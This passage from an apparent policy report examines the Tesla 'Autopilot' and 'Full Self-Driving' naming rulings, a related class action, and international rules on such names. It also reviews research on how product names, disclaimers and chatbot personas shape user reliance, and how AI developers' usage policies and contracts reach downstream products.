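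Tesla's better argument is about evidence. A survey shows how people interpret an advertisement when a researcher shows it to them, not whether owners misunderstood their cars. But advertising law usually asks whether words are likely to mislead a reasonable person, so a regulator need not find customers who were confused. The warnings show that Tesla gave accurate information somewhere. It would take experiments, rather than the judge's view of what a reasonable person would think, to find out whether drivers still believe what the name suggests after reading them.

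The California decision is a limited precedent because it is one agency's ruling in one company's licence case, it doesn't bind courts, and a judge could still overturn it in the court challenge. If Tesla wins, the court may throw out the finding that the company misled buyers, but the name would return only if Tesla chose to bring it back.

### What happened to each name

| Name | California's finding | In the United States | Elsewhere |
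|---|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | Ambiguous and misleading | Tesla ended it as a separate product in January 2026, also in Canada; existing cars keep the software | Still standard on new cars in Europe in early 2026 |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Plainly false | Tesla dropped it before the ruling | Replaced as in the US |
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Accepted by the DMV as making the need for supervision clear | Still in use, typically for $99 a month | "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China since May 2026 and in Europe since October 2026 |

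In the United States, Tesla has dropped the name "Autopilot", which Judge Cox found ambiguous. It still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", although she found the earlier name, "Full Self-Driving Capability", plainly false. Cox had noted the addition of "Supervised" and thought Tesla could easily clarify its marketing further, but the DMV asked for no more changes to that name.

The DMV rejected a disclaimer in 2022 and accepted one in 2026. The difference is that the 2022 disclaimer was a separate sentence on the website, while "(Supervised)" is part of the name and appears wherever Tesla prints the name in full. A limit stated in a product's name is much more likely to reach the user. "(Supervised)" is still lost when people shorten the name to FSD, as almost everyone does.

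In January 2026, Tesla also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. It then made Full Self-Driving available only by subscription, ending the option to buy it once for $8,000. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*, that change took effect on 14 February, the same day as the DMV's deadline. *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) notes that the base price also stopped including Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Both pages suggest that Tesla used the order as a pretext for moving to a more profitable business model. The timing fits, though Tesla could have planned the move anyway. Either way, the DMV could require Tesla to stop using a word, but it did not control what Tesla then charged for the feature.

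The change came faster in Europe, where Tesla needed permission to sell the system. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version in April 2026 and stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". In October, Tesla's European websites began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes this as a step to help secure approval in other countries. Schock's *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name misleading, and that nobody had confirmed any change to the software.

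Tesla now describes the same kind of Level 2 system as self-driving in the United States and as assisted driving in Europe and China. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) calls the Chinese name more truthful, which seems right. Tesla has shown that it can sell the system under a plain name, which weakens any claim that it needs the old one.

### The buyers' lawsuit

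Cox also considered whether Tesla should pay its customers back, but decided against it because the case had not established how much money they had lost and working it out would have been impractical. Buyers who wanted their money back had to sue. These suits are about what people paid and don't require anyone to have been hurt, unlike the case that led to the $243 million judgment against Tesla over a fatal crash.

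In early 2017, Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for the Full Self-Driving package. His case rests on two statements rather than on the name "Autopilot". Tesla claimed on its website that every car it built had the hardware needed for full self-driving, at a safety level substantially better than a human driver's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes both statements.

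LoSavio wanted to sue on behalf of other buyers too, in a class action. A court allows this only if the questions all the buyers share outweigh those that differ from one buyer to the next. In an advertising case, one of the hardest questions is who saw the advertisement.

In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin found that nearly all the buyers had probably seen the hardware claim, which was on Tesla's Autopilot page from October 2016 to August 2024. Tesla runs no television or magazine advertisements and has no independent dealers, so its website was the main written source of information about the package. Lin thought it reasonable to infer that people spending thousands of dollars on the package would read the page describing it. She compared the claim to a product label, which courts assume buyers see.

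She did not accept the same inference for the prediction about New York. Musk had made it four times, once at a press conference and three times on Twitter. He had over 200 million followers, but one of the posts drew only about 2,300 engagements and another about 300. There was also no evidence that the prediction had ever been on Tesla's website.

Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, only about 14,000, or roughly one in 800, opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors weren't there to buy Full Self-Driving, so the relevant figure was the share of buyers who had seen the page, which couldn't be worked out from the traffic data.

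Tesla again relied on its warnings. Lin answered that a buyer could believe both the manuals and the hardware claim, because the manuals described what the car could do now and the claim was about what it could do later. Tesla's website said self-driving features depended on software validation and regulatory approval, so a buyer might well have concluded that regulators were causing the delay. But the plaintiffs produced evidence that Tesla had never applied in California for approval to deploy a car at Level 3 or above.

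Lin certified two classes of California buyers who could seek refunds and a third that could seek a court order about future advertising. The classes covered only people who had bought before Tesla's arbitration agreement existed or had opted out of it. She left out people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because Tesla had never marketed that as full self-driving.

Tesla appealed, and Lin's court paused the case in January 2026. In April, while the appeal was under way, Musk acknowledged on an earnings call that millions of cars lacked the equipment to drive without supervision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), these were cars with Hardware 3, which Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023. His admission helped the buyers' factual case for those cars.

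The buyers still lost the appeal. On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the certification of all the classes. They held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, and that the plaintiffs couldn't show that every class member had encountered the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the ruling does not address whether Tesla's advertising was false. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the judges "did not fully appreciate the unique circumstances", referring to how central the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing.

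The case continues, but thousands of buyers can't pursue it as a class for now. Lin had found that no individual buyer would have much interest in suing alone, because the losses were small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Without the class, most of them will probably not pursue their claims.

The drivers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case and clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The classes won't be restored unless the court agrees to rehear the case and reaches a different result. Lawyers had filed a related *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in June, which makes the same allegations about the hardware and will presumably face the same question about which drivers saw which claims.

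The DMV and the buyers got opposite results from overlapping facts. Both had to show that Tesla's words were misleading, but the buyers also had to show that the words had reached each person in the class.

### How different countries regulate the words

In Germany's best-known case, the Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that businesses fund to police unfair competition, sued Tesla over advertising that included the phrases "Autopilot inklusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving". In July 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled that such phrases misled buyers, because an average customer would think that the car could drive without human intervention and that this was legal in Germany.

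This was a first-instance judgment that Tesla could appeal, though people often cite it as Germany's ban on the name. Tesla kept using the name in Europe afterward, and as late as early 2026 it still fitted "Basic Autopilot" as standard on new European cars. The judgment is good evidence of how one court read the words but much weaker evidence of a lasting rule. The European renaming in 2026 went further, and it followed pressure from officials who could withhold approval.

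In April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi electric car, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met representatives of nearly 60 companies. It told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertising for driver assistance, and to describe the systems by their automation level. The rule is easy to apply because officials can check an advertisement's words without judging how a reasonable buyer would understand them.

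Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve, by regulation, certain words and symbols for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A business that uses a reserved term for any other vehicle commits an offence. The Act does not list the words itself, and the government consulted in 2025 on which ones to choose. A separate offence covers any business communication that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

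The second offence matters because a list of words is easy to get around. "Autopilot" contains neither "autonomous" nor "self-driving", so a list of the obvious words would have missed the name that caused most of the trouble. A test based on a name's effect would cover it, but someone then has to prove that effect, which took years in California.

The California legislature also passed a statute about these names while the DMV's case was under way. Under section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, a manufacturer or dealer may not name a partial-automation feature, or describe it in marketing, in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that it makes the car autonomous or has a function it lacks. The seller must give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limits. A manufacturer must also provide this notice when a software update adds such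 a feature.

The duty to give notice after an update would be valuable for AI products, because companies can easily change them unannounced. The statute covers both makers and dealers. Britain's offences also apply to businesses generally, so a showroom could break the law with a poster that the manufacturer never saw. Such rules suit a deployment chain better than the DMV's case against Tesla, in which only one company was accused.

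### How far the precedent carries to AI products

Tesla designed, tested, named and sold the car, and wrote its manual. It knew the system's limits and also wrote the advertisements. As the District Court put it, the only way to buy a Tesla is through Tesla, so nobody downstream could have dropped the warnings. The case therefore shows one company's claim diverging from its own fine print, as LexisNexis's two promises did, but not what happens when a claim passes from a developer to an integrator and then a reseller.

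The name "Nurse Nell", like "Autopilot", has an innocent reading (an app about medicines) and a misleading one (a trained nurse). Under the DMV's reasoning, a clause in the terms of service would not fix that. But Larkfield did not choose the name, the pharmacy chain did not write the terms, and the app's maker may never have seen the test results that would have shown how misleading the name was. The Tesla case does not show how to divide responsibility among them.

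The DMV could also compare the names with a precise standard. Everyone agreed that the system was at Level 2, and the order could tell Tesla to drop the word or reach Level 3. AI products have no such scale. No standards body has set a level at which a chatbot counts as "safe for children" or a legal tool as "hallucination-free", and Pieces Technologies had to write its own scale of errors. Without an agreed boundary, a judge would have to rely on the company's own evidence or on what ordinary people take the words to mean.

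Rules from outside the AI industry limit how some words can be used. Many American states restrict who may call themselves a nurse, so a regulator could object to the name "Nurse Nell" without deciding how accurate the app is. The same is true of "lawyer" and "doctor", but not of words such as "trusted", "safe" and "child-friendly", which companies use far more often.

Adding a qualifier to the name would also help less than it does for cars. Drivers roughly understand "(Supervised)" to mean that they must watch the road and be ready to take the wheel. A carer using "Nurse Nell (Supervised)" wouldn't know what to watch. She can read the answer, but she can't tell whether it is wrong unless she already knows the dose or looks it up, and then she hardly needs the app. A useful qualifier would have to name the action, such as "check every dose with a pharmacist", which is too long for a name.

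The licences gave the DMV the unusual power to stop Tesla from selling cars in its biggest American market, and regulators in Europe could refuse approval. Tesla changed its wording in both places. A company that puts a chatbot in an app usually needs no licence to sell it, and the nearest equivalent to a licensing authority is the marketplace. Amazon could require an accurate name as a condition of its new approval for AI toys, though it answers to its shareholders rather than to the public.

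A class action like this one would be harder to bring against most AI products than against Tesla. Lin's argument depended on there being one seller with one website, and the appeals court still found it insufficient. Nurse Nell's buyers might have read the pharmacy's shelf label, an app-store listing, a brochure for care homes or nothing at all. Tesla also argued that its hardware had changed, so a claim might be false for some cars and true for others. Lin could answer that all the versions shared weaknesses, such as sensors that perform poorly in bad weather. A chatbot's buyers may have used different models under the same name, with no record of which model answered them.

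A claim in the product's name avoids part of this problem because every buyer sees the name. If the Ninth Circuit's approach stands, buyers will be able to sue as a group more easily over a deceptive name than over a deceptive web page, and companies will have a reason to put their boldest promises where only some customers will see them.

Tesla complied nearly five years after the first advertisement cited in the DMV's case, and more than eleven years after the first use of "Autopilot". Cars stay on the road for that long, so the ruling still mattered. DeepSeek served ten releases under one model name in nineteen months. A regulator working at the DMV's pace would probably rule on an AI product that had changed many times since the complaint or was no longer sold.

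## Do names and marketing change how people use a system?

The California judge had to decide what a reasonable person might believe about a car sold with "Autopilot". Whether that belief changes how the person drives is a separate question. Surveys can measure what people think a system can do. Owners can describe their own habits, but they may forget things or describe themselves too favourably. To find out what people do, researchers have to observe them, usually with cameras and sensors in the car, or record their choices in an experiment. There is good evidence on how names affect beliefs, but the evidence is weaker for measures closer to actual behaviour.

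### What people expect from the name alone

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers by telephone in 2018. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. The interviewers asked whether certain behaviours would be safe with the system on, without mentioning the carmakers or describing the systems. All five systems were Level 2, meaning the driver had to watch the road.

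Respondents were more likely to think each behaviour was safe with a system called "Autopilot" than with one under any other name. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each other name. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. About 800 people answered for each name, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

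Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. At least two-thirds of respondents therefore underestimated its hands-free ability, while nearly half overestimated Autopilot's.

Respondents didn't choose which names they heard, so Tesla enthusiasts picking the Tesla system can't explain the gap. But some respondents had probably read about Autopilot, so the survey may have measured the effect of the product's reputation as well as its name.

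*What's In A Name?* (2018), from the American motoring association AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. The figure covers several names together, so it can't show how many people would have expected the same of a system with a plainer name.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an experiment sponsored by AAA's research foundation. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used a Level 2 system. All of them drove the same 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to learn about a system called either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive". Within each group, drivers learned from a printed guide, a video or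 a demonstration on the road.

Both versions gave the same accurate safety information, but the DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The DriveAssist photograph showed a driver with her hands on her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive photograph showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video was lively but read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

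After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car could handle 7 of 18 driving situations, such as slowing for a toll booth, which the system could not do. The group was also significantly more confident about all 8 situations where a collision threatened. The researchers used a lenient one-sided test and did not adjust for the number of questions, but chance alone would produce only one or two such differences in 26 questions, and the study found 15.

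Each person then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first two-minute sample | 61% of the time | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all four samples | 77% | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four samples | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to cars alongside | 84% of drivers | 44% |
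| Thought the name made the system sound better than it was | 11% | 42% |

The marketing changed behaviour as well as beliefs. But Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so the hand measurements show confidence rather than misuse. The safety test came when the system handed back control without notice near the end of its mapped area. The researchers had decided in advance that four seconds was the longest acceptable delay, and by that limit the difference between the two groups could easily have been chance (p = 0.22). With a five-second limit, which they had not chosen beforehand, 23% of AutonoDrive drivers and 6% of DriveAssist drivers were too slow. The researcher sometimes told drivers to take the wheel, and some may have waited for that instruction, so these times are weak evidence of how quickly drivers would react on their own.

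Driving the car did not correct the false beliefs. Afterwards, the two groups disagreed about three collision situations instead of eight, mainly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident too. Before the drive, 27% of them wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62% did. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant half-hour drive improved people's general opinion of the system but didn't include the situations they were wrong about.

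The 42% who thought the name "AutonoDrive" oversold the system belonged to a group that continued to overestimate it. Some people may recognize that a name is exaggerated and still be influenced by the marketing around it.

Since the name, photographs and tone all changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the name alone. It is a fair test of a marketing campaign, where all three usually change together, but weaker support for a rule that bans one word and still allows photographs of a smiling driver.

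### What owners say and what drivers do

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) gives the group sizes as 200, 202 and 202. Users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things, such as eat or text, with the system on.

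Super Cruise came ahead of Autopilot among owners, whereas in Teoh's survey Autopilot stood out and Super Cruise did not. This suggests the name wasn't the main influence on owners. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and Cadillac's television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. IIHS names design, marketing and demographics as possible causes, but its survey can't separate them.

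The word "Assist" may help explain the low figure for ProPILOT Assist, but so may the system's design. Nissan's system requires hands on the wheel and keeps working when the driver steers a little. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla cars, which linked allowing some manual steering to drivers' willingness to steer.

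IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies that recorded what drivers did over a month. In one, 29 volunteers received a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* splits them into groups of 10, 10 and 9 because the cars' software changed during the study. All three groups ate, groomed or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unaided. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which did a lot of motorway driving, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

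In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a total of just over 12,000 miles. When the steering wheel sensor detected no hands, the car displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and eventually stopped and locked the driver out of the system. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these cases, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

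Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how soon they had to nudge the wheel. They also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the alerts, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. A company that counted only escalated warnings would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more careful.

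These two studies show that drivers can become less attentive with use, as IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) also reported from an earlier month-long study. They don't show what effect the names had, because neither tested the same car under different names. Drivers using Pilot Assist were distracted even though its name includes "Assist".

### What car salespeople told customers

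Car dealers, like resellers in the deployment chain, explain a product they did not build. In the spring of 2016, researchers from MIT's AgeLab posed as potential buyers at 18 dealerships around Boston, covering six brands in total. *Case Study of Today's Automotive Dealerships* (Abraham, McAnulty and colleagues, 2017) describes the visits as blind interviews, meaning that the salespeople did not know they were taking part in research.

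The team asked the first salesperson they met about six features, including adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. According to Consumerist's *Car Dealers Aren't Great At Explaining New Safety Features To Buyers* (2017), the team rated six of 17 salespeople as thorough, seven as satisfactory and four as poor. Two gave wrong information that could endanger a driver. A Ford salesperson claimed the car's pedestrian detection would prevent collisions at all speeds. According to the manual, it would not detect pedestrians above 50 mph or at night, and was unreliable in rain, snow and fog. A Chevrolet salesperson wrongly said drivers didn't need to brake during automatic parking.

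The study covered only 17 rated conversations in one city, with an average of three dealerships per brand. Even if the 17 salespeople had been a random sample of American car salespeople, two mistakes would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 36%. Comparisons between brands are even less reliable. Ford and Chevrolet did worst, for example, but another Chevrolet salesperson gave a thorough explanation. The two mistakes show that a salesperson can contradict the manual, but the study is too small to estimate reliably how often this happens.

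Hillary Abraham, who led the study, blamed a lack of training, high staff turnover and the expectation of more work after the sale, according to MIT News. Training seemed to make a difference. Subaru's salespeople were well prepared, and BMW had separate staff, called "geniuses", to explain the technology. *The Presentation of Intelligent Speed Assistance Systems in Car Showrooms*, on a feature that helps drivers keep to speed limits, also found that a salesperson's presentation can improve drivers' understanding.

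Abraham and colleagues did not observe customers' driving, so their study doesn't show whether bad advice affected it. In the AutonoDrive experiment, the closest thing to a sales talk was the researcher's demonstration. Drivers who received one kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the guide and 49% for those who watched the video. The demonstration group was also the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Seeing a trained person use the system smoothly may influence drivers more than any description of its limits.

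Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers online for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Buyers of new cars rated their own understanding of the cars' assistance features higher than buyers of used cars did, but the two groups did equally well when tested, and neither fully understood the systems. Most people who rented or borrowed a car with these features used them, but only a small share said that anyone had talked to them about the features first. The sample came from a crowdsourcing website, so it may not represent all drivers.

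*Critical Areas in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Safety* (Goddard, 2023) reviewed research on driver assistance covering the periods before purchase and after crashes. It found very little on how companies market and sell these systems, so the study of 17 salespeople carries more weight than it should.

### Disclaimers, accuracy rates and personas on AI products

Recent experiments with AI products test things a company like Nurse Nell's maker could put on a screen, though few use settings that resemble an app store or a care home.

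A disclaimer is the easiest option. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine or AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, one in ordinary text at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. The participants gave 378 sets of ratings. Trust was high throughout, averaging 3.94 out of 5, and how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly with its position. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

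That would be an awkward result for anyone who relies on disclaimers, but the study is weak evidence for it. It is a student project with a small, mostly male and highly educated sample, and nobody in it had to act on the advice. On its main question, people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so these ratings are a poor measure of how much the disclaimers influenced people.

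Labelling a chatbot as a machine may also fail to convince some people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) cites research by Shi and colleagues in which some users thought a chatbot was human even though it was explicitly labelled as a chatbot.

Stating an accuracy rate gives people a number to act on, but they may still rely on the AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. On a hard task, participants got 37.0% of the answers right working alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation from the AI made them more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8%. Someone who copied the AI would have scored about 76%, if it performed as usual.

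The participants relied on the AI less than the stated rate justified, whereas a boastful product page can encourage people to rely on it too much. The study can't show how the stated rate affected their reliance, because every participant saw the same rate. The study was also small. Its published test statistics imply about 27 participants.

Persuasive wording seems to have a clearer effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation written by a language model. Those who saw explanations followed the AI more often, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but it measures choices rather than opinions. It also suggests that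 fluent sales copy could do harm by making people follow bad answers along with good ones.

A persona is the identity a company gives its chatbot, such as a nurse, a friend or a government office. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, accepted more than half of the chatbots' wrong answers overall in clear-cut cases. ASHA-Bot, named after the workers, did no better than a neutral bot, and workers accepted 57.1% of its wrong answers. A bot that spoke for the health department did best, although one might expect a more official persona to increase over-reliance. Its score for calibrated trust, which is high when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, was 81.4%, against 26.0% across the whole set.

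The health department's name may not have caused this. The researchers found that the bot's interface slowed the workers down, and people who take longer may check answers more carefully whatever the bot is called. These workers could also judge the answers against their training.

Other studies of personas are about trust rather than reliance. In *Collective Voice* (2025), people used an eating disorder recovery chatbot that had the persona of either someone who had recovered or a mentor with no such experience. Many felt an emotional connection with the recovered persona, but this did not always make them trust its information. One participant did not think it had professional expertise, but said they might have if it had been a doctor persona. That is one person's guess about a product they hadn't used, though a name like "Nurse Nell" invites the same inference.

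In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India read conversations with two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Participants said Max sounded like a doctor, and 54% preferred it, though that could be due to chance. Several dismissed advice to rest because they expected a doctor to prescribe something. A chatbot's manner may therefore matter as much as its title, and a company could make its product more popular by having it give worse advice.

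### Other explanations for the results

A product's name could appear to change how people use it when something else is responsible. For example, people who already trust the technology may choose the product with the bold name. Several months of use may affect behaviour more than anything the buyer read beforehand, and warnings may work only at first.

| Study | What it measured | Did it compare names? | Could users' own choice of product explain it? | How long it followed people |
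|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh | Beliefs | Yes, with nothing else changed | No | One phone call |
| Singer and Jenness | Beliefs and driving | Yes, along with tone and pictures | No | About 31 miles |
| Mueller and colleagues | What owners say | Only across different cars | Yes | One survey of regular users |
| IIHS, Volvo and Tesla drivers | Driving | No | Largely not, as drivers hadn't bought the system | Four weeks |
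| Todkar | Ratings of text | No, disclaimers only | No | One session |

Self-selection is a serious problem for the survey of owners, because some people already have firm views about a technology. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked chatbot users how they decided whether to check an answer. Nineteen said they trusted chatbots by default, 31 said they distrusted them, and 149 didn't mention trust. If the 19 are also the people most likely to download an app called Nurse Nell, its users will check its answers less often than other people do, even if the name affects no one. Teoh, and Singer and Jenness, avoided this problem by assigning the names at random.

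The evidence on whether experience corrects people's beliefs about a system is mixed. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that didn't exist. Over three drives in six weeks, people's beliefs became more accurate, and those whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting the system least. Drivers on the road in Washington, by contrast, became more overconfident with experience, probably because they rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong.

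Users of AI advice are often in the same position as the Washington drivers, because a wrong answer about a pill looks much like a right one. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with the help of an AI assistant that generally improved their accuracy. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced it with one that gave deceptive answers. Participants mostly accepted them, and those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the questions right. People kept trusting the assistant after it was replaced, and the same might happen after an unannounced update.

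Warnings seem to lose some of their effect over time. The Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the reminder without paying more attention. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) had 15 people drive the same route ten times over two months, and the drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced. Todkar suggests that people ignore AI disclaimers out of habit, which is plausible, but a single-session study can't show a habit forming.

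The strongest evidence that introductory material can affect safety comes from another simulator study, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), also described by Singer and Jenness. People who had read material designed to increase their trust looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. But they were using a Level 3 system, which allows drivers to look away until it signals them to take over, and the study varied the system's description, not its name.

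None of these studies changed only the name and observed how people used a real product for months. A carmaker can't easily sell the same car under two names, but an app company could test a name in a few weeks. It could show half its new users "Nurse Nell" and the other half "Pill Reminder", then count how often each group opened the official leaflet before acting on an answer. Detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 25% would take about 1,300 people in each group.

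## What could keep a claim accurate along the chain?

Marketing can leave people with false beliefs that using the product doesn't correct, so the best time to fix a claim is before a buyer reads it. The model developer has the first opportunity, because an integrator must accept the developer's terms before it can build on the model.

### What developers let their customers say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect in their current form on 20 November, do not allow customers to "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorization". They also do not allow customers to offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. If Larkfield had the same rules, the name "Nurse Nell" would probably break them, whatever the app's terms of service said.

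OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* let a customer name the model inside its product if the reference is precise and accurate. The customer may not put a model's name in an app's title, because OpenAI is concerned that this confuses users. It also may not suggest that OpenAI endorses the product or print OpenAI's logo on physical merchandise. OpenAI can demand changes or withdraw its permission at any time.

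These rules protect OpenAI's brand better than they protect the user. A toy maker complies if it truthfully advertises the model's name, but a parent may still assume that the model's safety tests cover the toy. The toy maker doesn't have to say who the tests involved or which filter was on.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more effect on the product itself. If a customer uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend a treatment or a dose, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches the patient. The customer must also tell the patient that AI helped produce it. General information is exempt, so an app like Nurse Nell could explain what a heart medicine does, but it couldn't advise a resident about her missed pill until a nurse or pharmacist had checked the advice.

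The customer doesn't have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. An earlier version of the policy required businesses to disclose that they were using Anthropic's services to inform their recommendations. Under the current rule, a resident may know she is talking to an AI but not know whose system card to read.

### How far a contract reaches

Larkfield has a contract with the app's maker, but none with the pharmacy chain, the care home or the resident. Under xAI's business terms, for example, letting a customer build on its models creates no direct contract between xAI and the customer's end users.

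Developers respond by making the customer responsible for everyone further down. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, since replaced, the customer is responsible for everything people do through its app, must not let them break OpenAI's policies, and may not resell access to its account. A version that the US government approved in April 2026 has the same clauses on resale and responsibility for users (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products that contain Claude and to people who reach Claude through cloud hosts and authorised resellers. But a care-home resident has no agreement with the developer and has probably never heard of it.

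Developers require customers to pass on some conditions. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require the customer to notify users that factual statements in the AI's answers may be false and need independent checking. In a longer chain, such a notice reaches the end user only if every company copies it into its own contract or onto its own screen. If the app's maker, the pharmacy chain and the care home each pass on four out of five of the notices they receive, only about half will reach the resident.

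A developer's main sanction is to cut off access, and Anthropic can also warn a customer or slow down its service. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy suggests that cutting off access can work, but OpenAI announced it only after a consumer group had bought FoloToy's bear and published what the bear said. A developer can't cut off a customer that has its own copy of the model, such as one that has downloaded Meta's Llama.

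Until October 2022, developers who submitted an app to OpenAI for review had to wait for approval, according to the changelog in OpenAI's policy. In November 2022 the company also stopped requiring developers to register their apps and began monitoring for violations instead. Monitoring can catch a toy that tells a child where to find knives, but not a false claim on the toy's box, because the text on the box never passes through OpenAI's servers.

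A developer may see even less when customers use its model through a cloud host. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud, the company received data such as the volume of use, but not the content. The customer had to use "reasonable efforts" to make its own users comply.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models. The rule is aimed at resellers and doesn't cover an app merely because it has a model built in. The owner of a shadow API who hides their identity is unlikely to seek approval. But if OpenAI published a list of approved resellers, app-makers could check a seller before paying.

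Some contract terms can work even when the developer isn't watching. In its terms for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI promises to cover certain claims that an answer infringed someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. This gives customers a reason to keep the filters on. Larkfield could offer Nurse Nell's maker something similar, such as a discount or technical support that ends if the maker advertises results without stating their conditions.

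### Proving which model is answering

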